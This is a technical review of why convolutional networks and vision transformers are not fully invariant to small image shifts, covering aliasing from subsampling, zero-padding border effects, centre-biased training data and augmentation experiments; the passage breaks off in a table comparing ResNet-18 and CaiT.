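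The sampling theorem states that evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, or about two samples for each cycle of the finest pattern. The stripes repeat every two pixels, so stride 2 leaves only one sample per cycle. Blurring the row before subsampling would remove the stripes, so the output would no longer depend on the shift.

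A calculation by Chaman and Dokmanić shows how much the pooled result can change. They use Fourier transforms, but for stride 2 and an even number of pixels, simple sums are enough. Let z be the row just before subsampling, and let

S = z(0) + z(1) + z(2) + z(3) + …

A = z(0) − z(1) + z(2) − z(3) + …

The values at even positions add up to (S + A)/2 and those at odd positions to (S − A)/2. In the max-pooling example, z is 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, so S = 6 and A = −2. The two sums are therefore 2 and 4. A measures the strength of one-pixel stripes in the row. Global pooling after subsampling gives the same result before and after a one-pixel shift only if A is zero.

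### Shiftability

Azulay and Weiss formulated a more general condition for global pooling to work after downsampling. They took the term "shiftability" from Simoncelli and colleagues, who introduced it in 1992 for image transforms that predate modern networks. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, computed at every position, and let xᵢ be the positions that remain after subsampling. The response is shiftable if a fixed interpolation function B can recover it everywhere from the remaining values:

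r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)

By the sampling theorem, this is possible if the remaining positions are close enough together for the highest frequency in r. To prove that pooling then works, add up both sides over all positions x and change the order of the sums:

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The sum over B has the same value K for every i, because moving B along the row doesn't change its total. By the proof for stride 1, the left side stays the same when the image shifts, so the sum over the remaining positions must stay the same too. The argument also applies to the shifted image, because a shift doesn't change which frequencies an image contains.

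Shiftability is sufficient but not necessary for the pooled sum to stay the same after a one-pixel shift. At stride 2, the sum stays the same whenever A is zero, whereas shiftability excludes every frequency above the limit. Average pooling in pairs always makes A zero because each pixel contributes to exactly one average. On Zhang's row, it gives 0 1 0 1 before the shift and 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 after it, and both have a mean of 0.5.

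But a nonlinear function in a later layer can undo this. Azulay and Weiss start with a row that contains a single 1, blur it with weights 1 4 6 4 1, and keep every other value. The result is 0 4 4 0 for one position of the 1 and 1 6 1 0 when the 1 moves by one pixel. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next operation sets values below 5 to zero, they become 0 0 0 0 and 0 6 0 0, and the sums differ. Even an ideal blur doesn't prevent this, so blurring before each subsampling step makes a deep network less sensitive to shifts but doesn't guarantee invariance. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) therefore treats both nonlinear layers and downsampling as sources of aliasing.

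### The exact relation that remains

Downsampling leaves one exact relation intact. A layer with stride s keeps the values y(n) = z(sn). If z shifts by m · s positions, the layer keeps

z(sn − sm) = y(n − m)

which is the old output shifted by m. In a network with several downsampling layers, the strides multiply to a total stride S. A cyclic shift of the image by S pixels becomes a shift of the last feature map by one cell, and global pooling removes it. For a network with wrap-around borders and global pooling, f(Tx) = f(x) therefore holds exactly whenever T shifts the image by a multiple of S in each direction. (Mouton and colleagues call this relation shiftability, which can confuse anyone who has read Azulay and Weiss.)

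The relation covers few shifts. With five layers of stride 2, the total stride S is 32. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 cyclic shifts, including the zero shift, and the output must stay the same for only 49 of them. Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2, one of their networks, at 45, so the relation would cover one shift in 2,025. If a network's strides are all 1 or 2, its total stride must be a power of two, so testers should compute the total stride from the layer settings of the model they are testing.

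Zhang tested shift equivariance inside a VGG-type network on CIFAR-10. For every possible cyclic shift and every layer, he compared the feature map of the shifted image with the shifted feature map of the original. The two agreed perfectly up to the first subsampling step. After it, they agreed only for even shifts, and each further step doubled the spacing between shifts that agreed. The images are 32 pixels wide and the network's total stride is 32, so equivariance at the output applies only to shifts that return the image to its original position. A tester would have to check earlier layers, as Zhang did, or use larger images.

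The relation also helps distinguish aliasing from other causes of sensitivity to shifts. The tester makes a copy of the network in which every layer wraps around at the borders, and picks an image whose width and height are multiples of S. The tester then makes three comparisons, all with cyclic shifts.

| Borders | Shift | What a difference beyond rounding error means |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap-around | S pixels | A fault in the code, or a layer that depends on position, such as a fully connected one |
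| Wrap-around | 1 pixel | Aliasing, provided that the shift by S made no difference |
| As in the original network | S pixels | An effect of the borders, provided that the wrap-around copy passed with the same shift |

Wrapping around disturbs the even spacing of the samples unless the image width is a multiple of the stride. In a row of seven pixels, stride 2 keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, but positions 6 and 0 become neighbours when the row wraps around. Chaman and Dokmanić warn of such artefacts for odd-sized images. InceptionResNetV2 normally takes images 299 pixels wide, so a tester would have to choose another size.

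With trained weights, the copy may classify less accurately than the original, because the weights were trained with different border handling. This doesn't affect the exact relation, but the size of the differences in the copy only roughly indicates their size in the original.

### One-pixel changes in three networks

Azulay and Weiss measured how much this matters in practice by testing three image classifiers in wide use at the time, all trained on ImageNet with random crops. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct.

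| Network | Layers | Top-1 accuracy | Pooling layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 16 | 71.5% | 5 |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 75.9% | 1 |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 134 | 80.4% | 5 |

For the final version of the paper, which Azulay and Weiss published in 2019, they drew 1,000 random ImageNet images and made two versions of each that differed by one pixel. They did this in four ways:

- They cut a crop out of the photograph, then moved the crop window by one pixel.
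- They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background, then moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background by inpainting, a procedure that extends the colours of the photograph outwards.
- They kept the shrunken photograph in place and changed its size by one pixel.

They then counted how often a one-pixel change altered the highest-scoring label. The share ranged from about 5 per cent for crops to nearly 30 per cent, and it was much higher for shrunken photographs on a background than for crops. These shares correspond to a consistency of about 95 to 70 per cent.

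Zhang's results support the lower end. He ran ResNet50 on short clips in which a photograph shifts slightly from frame to frame, and the label changed between consecutive frames 4.9 per cent of the time. Later papers tend to quote the upper end. For example, Chaman and Dokmanić report a 30 per cent chance that a one-pixel shift changes the output, but don't mention the protocol.

The 2018 version of the paper reports a similar number for a different measurement. Azulay and Weiss moved 200 photographs across a larger frame one pixel at a time and found that about 28 per cent had at least one abrupt change, meaning that the correct label entered or left the network's five highest-scoring labels after a single step. Because each photograph had many chances to fail, this figure is closer to a worst-case measure than to an average over single shifts, and it gives little information about any particular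 shift.

All these figures come from networks that date from before 2018, and newer models use other architectures and far more training data. But *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that one-pixel crop shifts still changed some labels in more recent models, and *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) also starts from the premise that aliasing causes the problem.

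### Is aliasing the cause?

In the crop protocol, a label may change because of the shift itself, because a few edge pixels differ between the two images, or because the networks process the borders differently from the middle. To look for the cause inside the networks, Azulay and Weiss counted how often the sum over a randomly chosen feature map changed by more than 20 per cent of its mean as each of ten random images shifted. This sum should stay constant if a layer is shiftable. In ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, these changes were more frequent in deeper layers.

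They also trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without, and both reached about 80 per cent accuracy. The network without subsampling was perfectly invariant when they shifted shrunken images on a black background, although it had never seen images of that size in training. This is the best evidence that subsampling causes the sensitivity to shifts, because the sensitivity disappeared without it. Removing subsampling isn't practical for large images, however. Zhang estimates that running every layer of a VGG network without stride would multiply the computation in its later blocks by 4, 16, 64 and 256.

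Mouton and colleagues found that subsampling can also make a network less sensitive to shifts. They compared a network's output vectors before and after random shifts of up to ten pixels on CIFAR-10, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. With 5×5 pooling windows, similarity rose from 0.62 without subsampling to 0.79 with a total stride of 8. With 2×2 windows, it fell from 0.63 to 0.61.

These results are compatible with the proofs. Without global pooling, the last layer responds to the position of features, and a stride of 8 reduces an eight-pixel shift to one cell. The wide windows smooth the feature map before subsampling, so neighbouring values are similar and it matters less which ones the layer keeps. So although subsampling destroys an exact guarantee, it can improve approximate invariance in networks whose outputs never had that guarantee.

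### Does invariance decrease with depth?

Azulay and Weiss concluded from the 2018 experiments that deeper networks are less invariant, though more accurate. Three networks are too few to establish this, and the three they tested differ in more than depth. VGG16 has five pooling layers among its 16 layers and ResNet50 has only one among 50, so ResNet50 does much less smoothing before it subsamples. Azulay and Weiss give this difference as a likely reason the deeper networks are less invariant.

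Zhang's measurements allow a cleaner comparison because he tested four networks from the same family, ResNet. He cropped each ImageNet photograph at two random shifts and recorded how often the network gave both crops the same label. The deeper networks did so more often, with agreement of 85.1 per cent for 18 layers, 87.6 per cent for 34, 89.2 per cent for 50 and 89.8 per cent for 101.

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, also found that stability increased with depth, in this case from layer to layer within trained networks. They distorted images smoothly while keeping the edges fixed, then divided the resulting change in a layer's response by the change caused by random noise of the same size. This ratio fell steadily towards the output. The finding doesn't contradict the changing sums in Azulay and Weiss's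 feature maps, because the ratio is a relative measure and a smooth distortion isn't a shift of the whole image.

The exact relation is guaranteed for fewer shifts as a network gets deeper, because each subsampling layer multiplies the total stride. A deeper network can still be less sensitive in practice if training has made up for the lost guarantee.

### The objection about untypical images

Petrini and colleagues object that earlier studies of shifts either cropped the images or used images whose statistics were very different from those of the training set. A small photograph in the middle of a black frame is an unusual ImageNet picture. A network may misclassify it for that reason, and may still classify ordinary photographs correctly when they are shifted.

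Azulay and Weiss accept much of this and base their reply on the distinction between full and partial invariance. Full invariance means that the output stays the same when any pattern shifts, however odd it looks. The convolutional architecture was supposed to provide this, so a photograph in a black frame is a fair counterexample. Random crops during training can teach only partial invariance, which holds for images that resemble the training set.

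One experiment varied the size of the embedded photograph to test whether partial invariance explains the gap between the protocols. When the photograph nearly filled the frame, at about 220 pixels, a one-pixel shift changed the label about 10 per cent of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate was about 30 per cent for the two deeper networks. Both cases used the same kind of background and shift, so the embedding itself cannot account for the difference.

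In another test, which used no backgrounds, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 crops and measured how typical each was by its similarity, in ResNet50 features, to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A close-up of a dog's face is typical, for example, while the same dog at a distance among other objects is not. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the label for the most typical images, but did so nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical, even though these were ordinary photographs cropped the same way as the networks' training images.

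Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that had been shrunk and shifted, or enlarged and cropped. This added variety made the networks more invariant, but mainly to changes within the range used in training.

The objection therefore shows that a rate of 30 per cent doesn't estimate how often a slight camera movement would have changed the label of a typical ImageNet photograph. But it doesn't show that convolution makes a network invariant, and a changed label is still a failure where the task demands the same answer, even if the image is unusual. In the 2018 version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss halved the size of photographs and placed them at random positions in a larger frame. Human accuracy did not suffer, but the networks' accuracy fell below 50 per cent. The change in size contributed to that drop as well as the change in position, but the photographs still clearly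 showed the labelled objects.

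## Image borders and training data as sources of position sensitivity

The exact relation for cyclic shifts holds only if every layer wraps around at the borders. Most convolutional networks instead use zero padding, where each layer surrounds its input with zeros. The filter can then be centred on the outermost pixels, so the feature map keeps its size. But the zeros also mark the image's borders, whatever the image shows, so they give the network information about absolute position. Whether a network learns to rely on this information depends largely on its training data.

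### How zero padding marks position

When a filter with the weights 1 1 1 is applied to a row of nine pixels that all have the value 1, it outputs 3 everywhere except at the two ends. There, one of its weights falls on the zero padding, so it outputs 2. Applying the filter two more times spreads this difference inward.

| | Row |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| After one layer | 2 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 2 |
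| After two layers | 5 8 9 9 9 9 9 8 5 |
| After three layers | 13 22 26 27 27 27 26 22 13 |

With wrap-around borders, the rows would contain only 3s, only 9s and only 27s. With zero padding, the outer three values at each end of the last row differ according to their distance from the border, although the input is uniform. Each layer extends this border effect one place further inward. Downsampling speeds this up because, at a total stride of 8, one place in the feature map corresponds to eight pixels of the image.

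These values do not distinguish left from right, but those from an asymmetrical filter can. The filter 0 0 1 copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour, which moves the row one place to the left. It turns 0 0 0 0 0 1 into 0 0 0 0 1 0, and 1 0 0 0 0 0 into 0 0 0 0 0 0 because the 1 leaves the output. Global max pooling then gives 1 for the first row and 0 for the second, so the result of a single convolutional layer with pooling depends on which end the 1 was at.

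Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same patch in the top left or bottom right corner of an image. A network with one 5×5 filter and global max pooling identified the corner perfectly. They explain this by counting how many outputs each pixel contributes to. With a three-weight filter and zero padding, an inner pixel contributes to three outputs, but a pixel at the end of a row contributes to only two. Wrapping the row around makes the counts equal. So does full convolution, which adds enough zeros around the image for every weight to pass over every pixel.

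Full convolution stops responses from falling outside the output, but the border still affects the output unless the image is zero there. On the row of nine 1s, it gives 1 2 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 2 1, with smaller values at the ends than in the middle.

### When position becomes a shortcut

Kayhan and van Gemert also tested whether networks use position when the task doesn't require it. Each image showed a red block and a green block on a black background, and a small network had to decide which colour was on the left. In the training images, the pairs with red on the left were near the top and the other pairs were near the bottom, so the network could use either colour order or vertical position. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

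| Border handling | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a score of 8.4 per cent means that the network with zero padding mostly classified by height. Removing the padding made this worse, because a pixel at the edge then contributes to even fewer outputs. The wrap-around network did not use height but was less accurate. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute the lower accuracy to content wrapping in from the opposite edge. Another possible reason is that red is both to the left and to the right of green when the image wraps around.

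The experiment was designed to reward the use of height, and the effect on ordinary photographs is much smaller. Kayhan and van Gemert trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how often a network gave the same label to two random diagonal shifts of an image, each of up to 64 pixels. Replacing zero padding with full convolution raised this consistency from 87.6 to 90.1 per cent in the 34-layer network, the largest gain, and from 90.8 to 91.7 per cent in the 101-layer network. Most of the inconsistency remained, and aliasing is a likely cause.

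The border signal can reach the whole image. In another experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether networks could tell if a small photograph was in the top left or bottom right of a black square, and surrounded the square with increasingly wide black frames. A ResNet-18 could still tell the positions apart with a 128-pixel frame, which is wider than the 112 pixels that separate the center of a 224-by-224 image from its border. The networks that did best had trained on this task, so the result shows what a network can do with the border signal, but an ordinary classifier may use it much less.

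### Reading position from feature maps

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze the weights of VGG16 and ResNet-152, then trained a small readout layer on the feature maps to produce the same image for every photograph, a gradient that rises steadily from left to right. Because this target is unrelated to the photograph's content, the readout can't produce it without position information.

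The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted values rise in the same order as the gradient and 0 if there is no relation. The readout scored 0.012 directly on the pixels, 0.742 on VGG16's feature maps and 0.933 on the ResNet's. When the input was a completely black image, it scored 0.751 and 0.987 on the two networks' feature maps, so the position information can't have come from the objects in the photographs.

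The score rose with depth, from 0.101 for the first block of VGG16 to 0.657 for the fifth. This is consistent with a signal that moves inward from the border layer by layer. The readout also receives more feature maps from deeper blocks, which may explain part of the rise, but the score still rose between the fourth and fifth blocks, which have the same number.

When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16 but kept its trained weights, the score for reading out position fell from 0.742 to 0.381. Adding one ring of zero padding to a readout applied directly to pixels raised its score from 0.012 to 0.274. Padding is therefore a major source of position information, though the remaining 0.381 has no clear explanation.

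Some tasks may benefit from position information. Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch to segment images, and the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 23.1 per cent with padding and 12.3 per cent without. They attribute the difference to position information. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation for such losses. Without padding, pixels in a large outer area contribute to far fewer outputs, so the network also loses much of the image content there. Islam and colleagues' comparison can't separate these two effects.

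### A missed traffic light

Alsallakh and colleagues investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the car had moved forward slightly. To find the cause, they ran the detector on an image of zeros. A blank image stays the same under every cyclic shift, so if all layers wrapped around at the borders, every feature map would also stay the same and would therefore have one value throughout. Any pattern in the maps must therefore come from the borders.

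The first layer's feature maps were uniform because the image and the padding were both zero. The second layer's maps had a rim one pixel wide because the first layer had added constants that made its output differ from the zero padding. The rim widened with every layer, and in the deeper layers it turned into lines that spread inward.

One of these lines, near the top of the image, made the detector favour "background". The detector gave a clearly visible traffic light there a score of only 7 per cent, but scored it highly when the researchers moved the scene up or down. They then replaced the zeros with mirror padding, which fills the frame with a reflection of the pixels along the edge, and the detector could find lights in the former blind spot. After retraining with mirror padding, its average precision rose from 49.6 to 57 per cent, where a detection was correct if its box overlapped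 the true one by at least half.

The lines differed from one border to another, and Alsallakh and colleagues traced this to uneven padding. Suppose a layer with stride 2 and a filter three pixels wide processes a row of eight pixels, numbered 0 to 7, with one zero added at each end. The filter covers positions −1 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. The next step would cover 7 to 9, but the padded row ends at 8, so the filter uses only the zero on the left. In a row of nine pixels, the filter takes one more step and uses both zeros.

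A ResNet has five downsampling layers, so its padding is equal on all sides only if the image's width and height are each one more than a multiple of 32. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, all five layers use padding zeros only on the left and top. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five networks on images of 225 by 225 pixels, where the extra row and column held no image information. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five, for example from 75.65 to 76.01 per cent for ResNet-50. The larger size also enlarges the last feature map from 7 by 7 to 8 by 8, so the gain may not come entirely from the padding.

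Alsallakh and colleagues suspect that uneven padding partly explains why other researchers could decode position from feature maps. This explanation may apply to the ResNet that Islam and colleagues used but not to their VGG16, whose downsampling layers use no padding and divide an input width of 224 evenly.

### Later evidence on borders

In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) compared many ways of handling image borders. They confirmed that zero padding leads networks to encode position and found that this can help or hurt, depending on the task.

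*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite images with machine learning, warns that many models are most confident at the centre of each image patch and less so towards its borders, which leaves visible seams when the patches are joined. It identifies zero padding and strides as the main causes in convolutional networks. By contrast, *TerraNostra-Bench* (2026) reports almost no border effect in models of land use. Adding 16 or 32 pixels of real surroundings to each 256-by-256 patch changed accuracy and region overlap by between −0.53 and +0.31 per cent. However, these are averages over whole patches, and pixels within four pixels of the edge make up only about 6 per cent of a patch, so a seam could be obvious on the map yet barely change the average.

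### What centred photographs teach

Photographers usually put their subject in the middle of the picture. Azulay and Weiss illustrated this in ImageNet by marking the dogs' eyes in the photographs of Tibetan terriers. Nearly all were close-ups with the face in the centre, so the position of the eyes and the distance between them varied little. Their statistical tests across ImageNet's categories also showed strong biases in the position and size of objects.

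Azulay and Weiss argue that training on random crops may not solve this problem, even though a network is as likely to train on a crop as on the same crop moved by one pixel. Training only reduces the error on the training images, and a network can classify every training crop of a terrier correctly with a rule that works only for large faces in typical surroundings. The loss is then close to zero, so training does not favour a rule that would also work for a small dog in the corner of a landscape. This would explain why one-pixel shifts rarely changed the labels of typical photographs but often changed those of unusual ones. It also fits the similar failure rates of three quite different networks, since all three had learned from the same photographs.

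Ordinary test sets have the same bias towards centred subjects, so a model can score well on them and still do poorly on off-centre subjects. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier evidence that subjects are mostly centred even in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two collections meant to differ from the usual training images.

In *AIM* (2025), ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent convolutional network, was less accurate at identifying birds at the edge of the image (77 per cent) than centred birds. But some of the birds at the edge were only partly visible, so position was not the only difference. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) uses synthetic images to isolate the effect of position, and reports a centre bias in CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions.

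### Invariance that carries over to new objects

If biased training data limit invariance, better data should extend it. Biscione and Bowers (2021) tested this in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, using objects of 50 by 50 pixels on a black canvas of 224 by 224. They trained each network with all objects at the left edge, then tested it on the same objects everywhere else, so any error had to come from the change of position.

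VGG16 with random initial weights learned to recognise handwritten letters at the left edge of the canvas but scored only about 5 per cent when tested across the whole canvas. Guessing would score 3.8 per cent. With initial weights pretrained on ImageNet, it scored 84 per cent. Of the standard architectures tested, only DenseNet-121 did well on most datasets without ImageNet pretraining.

Pretraining can also use letters instead of photographs. VGG16 first learned letters at random positions across the canvas, then digits at the left edge only. It recognised the digits across the whole canvas with 96.8 per cent accuracy, so what it had learned about position from letters also applied to digits.

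Whether a network recognises objects at new positions depends on how objects move during training. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine regions and showed two letters in each, so objects appeared across the whole canvas but each letter stayed in its region. The network then failed to recognise letters outside their regions, and did not learn to recognise digits at new positions either. In another experiment, they left the upper right quarter of the canvas empty during training, and the network recognised letters there only some of the time.

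Biscione and Bowers also compared the network's internal vectors for an object at different positions. Let T be the average similarity between two shifted copies of the same object, and U the average similarity between different objects. Their measure is

I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

The score equals 1 if shifting an object changes nothing, and 0 if two copies of one object differ as much as two different objects. Subtracting U matters because some untrained networks give nearly the same vector for every image, so they would pass a plain similarity test although they can't tell any objects apart. Untrained networks mostly scored below 0.2, and networks trained on shifted objects averaged 0.83 on datasets they had never trained on.

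This seems to conflict with Azulay and Weiss, who found that augmentation taught invariance mainly for images like those used in training, but the two studies changed different things. Biscione and Bowers used new shapes and kept the object size, canvas and black background the same. Azulay and Weiss also changed the image size, and invariance dropped. Networks can therefore apply learned invariance to new shapes, but this doesn't mean it extends to new sizes or surroundings.

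Further training can also reduce learned invariance. One group of networks learned to recognise rendered 3D objects all over the canvas with at least 95 per cent accuracy. After more training on the same objects at the left edge only, their accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6 per cent.

### How much of the gain from augmentation comes from shifts

Bouchacourt and colleagues separated the effects of crop size and crop position by training an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet with different kinds of crops.

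| Augmentation during training | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (centre crop only) | 63.49% |
| Random size, always centred | 67.84% |
| Random shift of up to 30%, fixed size | 69.14% |
| Standard random crops | 70.05% |

Shifts alone produced 5.65 of the 6.56 points gained with standard augmentation, or 86 per cent. Changes of size alone produced 66 per cent, so leaving out the shifts reduces the gain by only 34 per cent. The two kinds of variation largely substitute for each other, perhaps because both give the network more varied images to learn from.

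Bouchacourt and colleagues also compared the network's internal vectors before and after a shift, because accuracy doesn't measure invariance. Training without augmentation already made the network more invariant to shifts, and augmentation added only a little. They conclude that most of the invariance comes from the photographs themselves. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) had found augmentation to be the most important factor for handwritten digits. These findings can both be right because the digits are centred, so training without augmentation includes hardly any shifts, whereas objects in photographs vary at least somewhat in position. In both studies, the architecture mattered less than the training data.

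### Why a test result belongs to a trained model

The name of a network's architecture is a poor guide to how it will do in a shift test. VGG16 scored 5 or 84 per cent on shifted letters depending on its initial weights, and the small network that classified colour order scored 8.4 or 89.7 per cent on the reversed images depending on its border handling. A tester should therefore record the padding, image size, crop method and training data with each result, and repeat the test after any fine-tuning.

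A failure near the border is usually a robustness failure, not a software fault. Zero padding works as intended, and the exact relation doesn't cover networks that use it. To check the code, the tester needs a copy of the network with wrap-around borders and an image width that is a multiple of the total stride. For a ResNet, a width of 224 pixels meets this requirement and 225 doesn't, although 225 gives more even padding in the original network.

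The source images also affect the result. Shifting centred photographs by a few pixels tests the network where training has probably made it most reliable. Biscione and Bowers instead placed each object at every point of a 19 by 19 grid across the canvas and plotted the accuracy at each point. Such a map can reveal a narrow blind spot, like the traffic-light detector's, that would barely lower the average consistency over random positions.

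## Vision transformers and vision-language models under small image shifts

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token. This step is a convolution with a large stride, so a one-pixel shift can change every token. Training strongly affects how much the final answer changes, as it does in convolutional networks.

### Patches and position encodings

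Take a single row of pixels and let p be the width of a patch. Each number in the vector of token k is a weighted sum of the pixels in patch k:

y(k) = b + Σ w(u) · x(pk + u)

where u runs from 0 to p − 1. Every patch has the same weights. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is a convolution with a filter p pixels wide and a stride of p. It produces one feature map for each number in the token's vector.

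Suppose the row is 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 and each patch is four pixels wide.

| Cyclic shift to the right | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 2 3 4 | 5 6 7 8 |
| 1 pixel | 8 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 7 |
| 4 pixels | 5 6 7 8 | 1 2 3 4 |

If a row of eight distinct pixels is split into two four-pixel patches, a cyclic shift of one pixel changes the content of both patches, while a shift of four pixels only swaps their order. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* that a cyclic shift by a whole number of patches only reorders the tokens. A 224-by-224 image with 16-by-16 patches has 50,176 cyclic shifts, and 196 of them, or one in 256, leave the set of tokens unchanged.

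Without position encodings, self-attention followed by an average over all tokens would give exactly the same output after this reordering. But the standard vision transformer adds an absolute position encoding to each token, a learned vector specific to one place in the patch grid. If a cat's ear fills one patch and the image shifts by 16 pixels, the ear's pixels produce the same numbers as before, but the model adds the vector for the neighbouring place. The resulting sum is different, so the invariance is no longer exact.

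Rojas-Gomez and colleagues show that relative position encodings, which depend only on the distance between tokens, still fail when the image wraps around. In a row of four tokens, the first and last are three places apart. A cyclic shift by one patch to the right moves the last token to first place and the first to second, so the two become neighbours and the model gives them a different encoding.

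A tester can check the code of a standard vision transformer by setting all position encodings to zero and shifting the image cyclically by one patch. The scores must then stay the same apart from rounding error, whatever the other weights are.

Some vision transformers use design elements from convolutional networks. Swin, for example, computes attention within small windows of neighbouring tokens and merges neighbouring tokens between stages to reduce their number. Both steps use a fixed grid. Merging tokens is another strided convolution, and unless the tokens shift by a multiple of the window size, each window gets a different group of tokens.

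Rojas-Gomez and colleagues compared the labels that vision transformers gave to two random cyclic shifts of each ImageNet photograph. An unmodified CvT, a transformer with added convolutional layers, gave both versions the same label only 86.9 per cent of the time, although the paper introducing CvT lists shift invariance among the properties it gained. Swin, SwinV2 and MViTv2 scored between 86.7 and 90.0 per cent. With crop shifts, all four models scored between 92.4 and 93.9 per cent.

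### Are convolutional networks more tolerant of shifts?

Michaeli and Soudry state that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. Their crop-shift experiment doesn't test this comparison, because it includes only transformers and hybrids. The plain vision transformer did worst under crop shifts, but it did better than the unmodified hybrids when the images moved by fractions of a pixel.

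Other measurements suggest that transformers are at least as tolerant. In Zhang's crop-shift test, his 50-layer ResNet gave the same prediction after a shift for 89.2 per cent of photographs. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues followed the same protocol, and all four of their transformers were more consistent than that. Those transformers were also more accurate, though, so better training may explain the difference. To account for accuracy, *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) compared a vision transformer with a trend line for convolutional networks as the crop window moved by up to 16 pixels. The transformer's accuracy was slightly above the line.

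The largest comparison covers 410 image classifiers. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) describe it in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. Instead of shifting an image by whole pixels, they measured how fast the output starts to change when the image begins to move. Let Tₜ be a shift by a distance t, which can be a fraction of a pixel, with interpolation between neighbouring pixels. The Lie derivative of a model f at image x is

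Lf(x) = lim (1/t) · [T'₋ₜ f(Tₜx) − f(x)] as t → 0

The formula shifts the image by t, runs the model, shifts the output back by the same distance and compares it with the original output. If f is equivariant, the two outputs are equal and Lf(x) is zero. A classifier's scores have no position, so T' leaves them unchanged, and Lf(x) is the rate at which the scores change as the image shifts. For example, if the score for "cat" rises from 2.00 to 2.03 when the image moves by a tenth of a pixel, the rate is about 0.3 per pixel. Gruver and colleagues squared these rates, averaged them over all scores and images, and called the result the local equivariance error.

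They didn't have to choose a small value for t, because automatic differentiation, the technique that computes derivatives during training, gives the limit directly. The Lie derivative also follows a version of the chain rule. If a layer h feeds into a layer f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

Here df is the derivative of f at h(x), which describes how strongly f amplifies or dampens small changes in its input. Applying the rule repeatedly splits a network's error into one contribution from each layer.

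Fractional shifts also reveal errors that whole-pixel shifts don't. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values −1 and 1, and the next layer sets negative values to zero. If a half-pixel shift comes first, it averages the two pixels to 0, and the layer leaves that unchanged. If the layer comes first, it turns the pixels into 0 and 1, and the half-pixel shift gives 0.5. The layer commutes with every whole-pixel shift but not with this half-pixel shift.

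In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear layers. In vision transformers, the patch embedding (the step that turns patches into tokens) contributed the most, as expected from its large stride. The other nonlinear operations contributed about equally to the rest.

Across the 410 models, the more accurate ones had smaller equivariance errors. At equal accuracy, Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers, and some trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. Two other measures, with shifts of up to ten pixels, showed similar trends.

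Errors grew by comparable amounts for both kinds of network on images unlike the training set, such as medical scans, although one might expect convolution to help there because weight sharing applies to any input.

However, comparing models at equal accuracy can hide how much an architecture reduces the data needed to reach that accuracy. If a transformer needed ten times as much data as a convolutional network to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and had learned the same tolerance to shifts by then, the comparison would show no difference between them.

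### Training both kinds of network on the same images

*Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) compared architectures trained on the same data and found a clear advantage for convolution. Gunasekar trained an 18-layer ResNet and CaiT, a vision transformer, from scratch on CIFAR-10, with each 32-by-32 image centred in a 48-by-48 frame filled with the training set's average colour. She measured accuracy with the test images at each of the 17 by 17 possible positions in the frame. No shift cut off any part of the image, and the training images had the same frame.

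Without augmentation, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 90.9 per cent in the centre to 81.8 per cent at the worst position. The accuracy of the architectures without convolution could drop by as much as 30 to 50 per cent, and even a shift of one or two pixels could lower it substantially. Part of the ResNet's drop came from batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages from the training images. With a different kind of normalisation, its accuracy fell only from 91.5 to 88.0 per cent.

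Augmentation nearly closed the gap. The table gives accuracy on centred test images.

| Augmentation during training | ResNet-18 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 77.6% |
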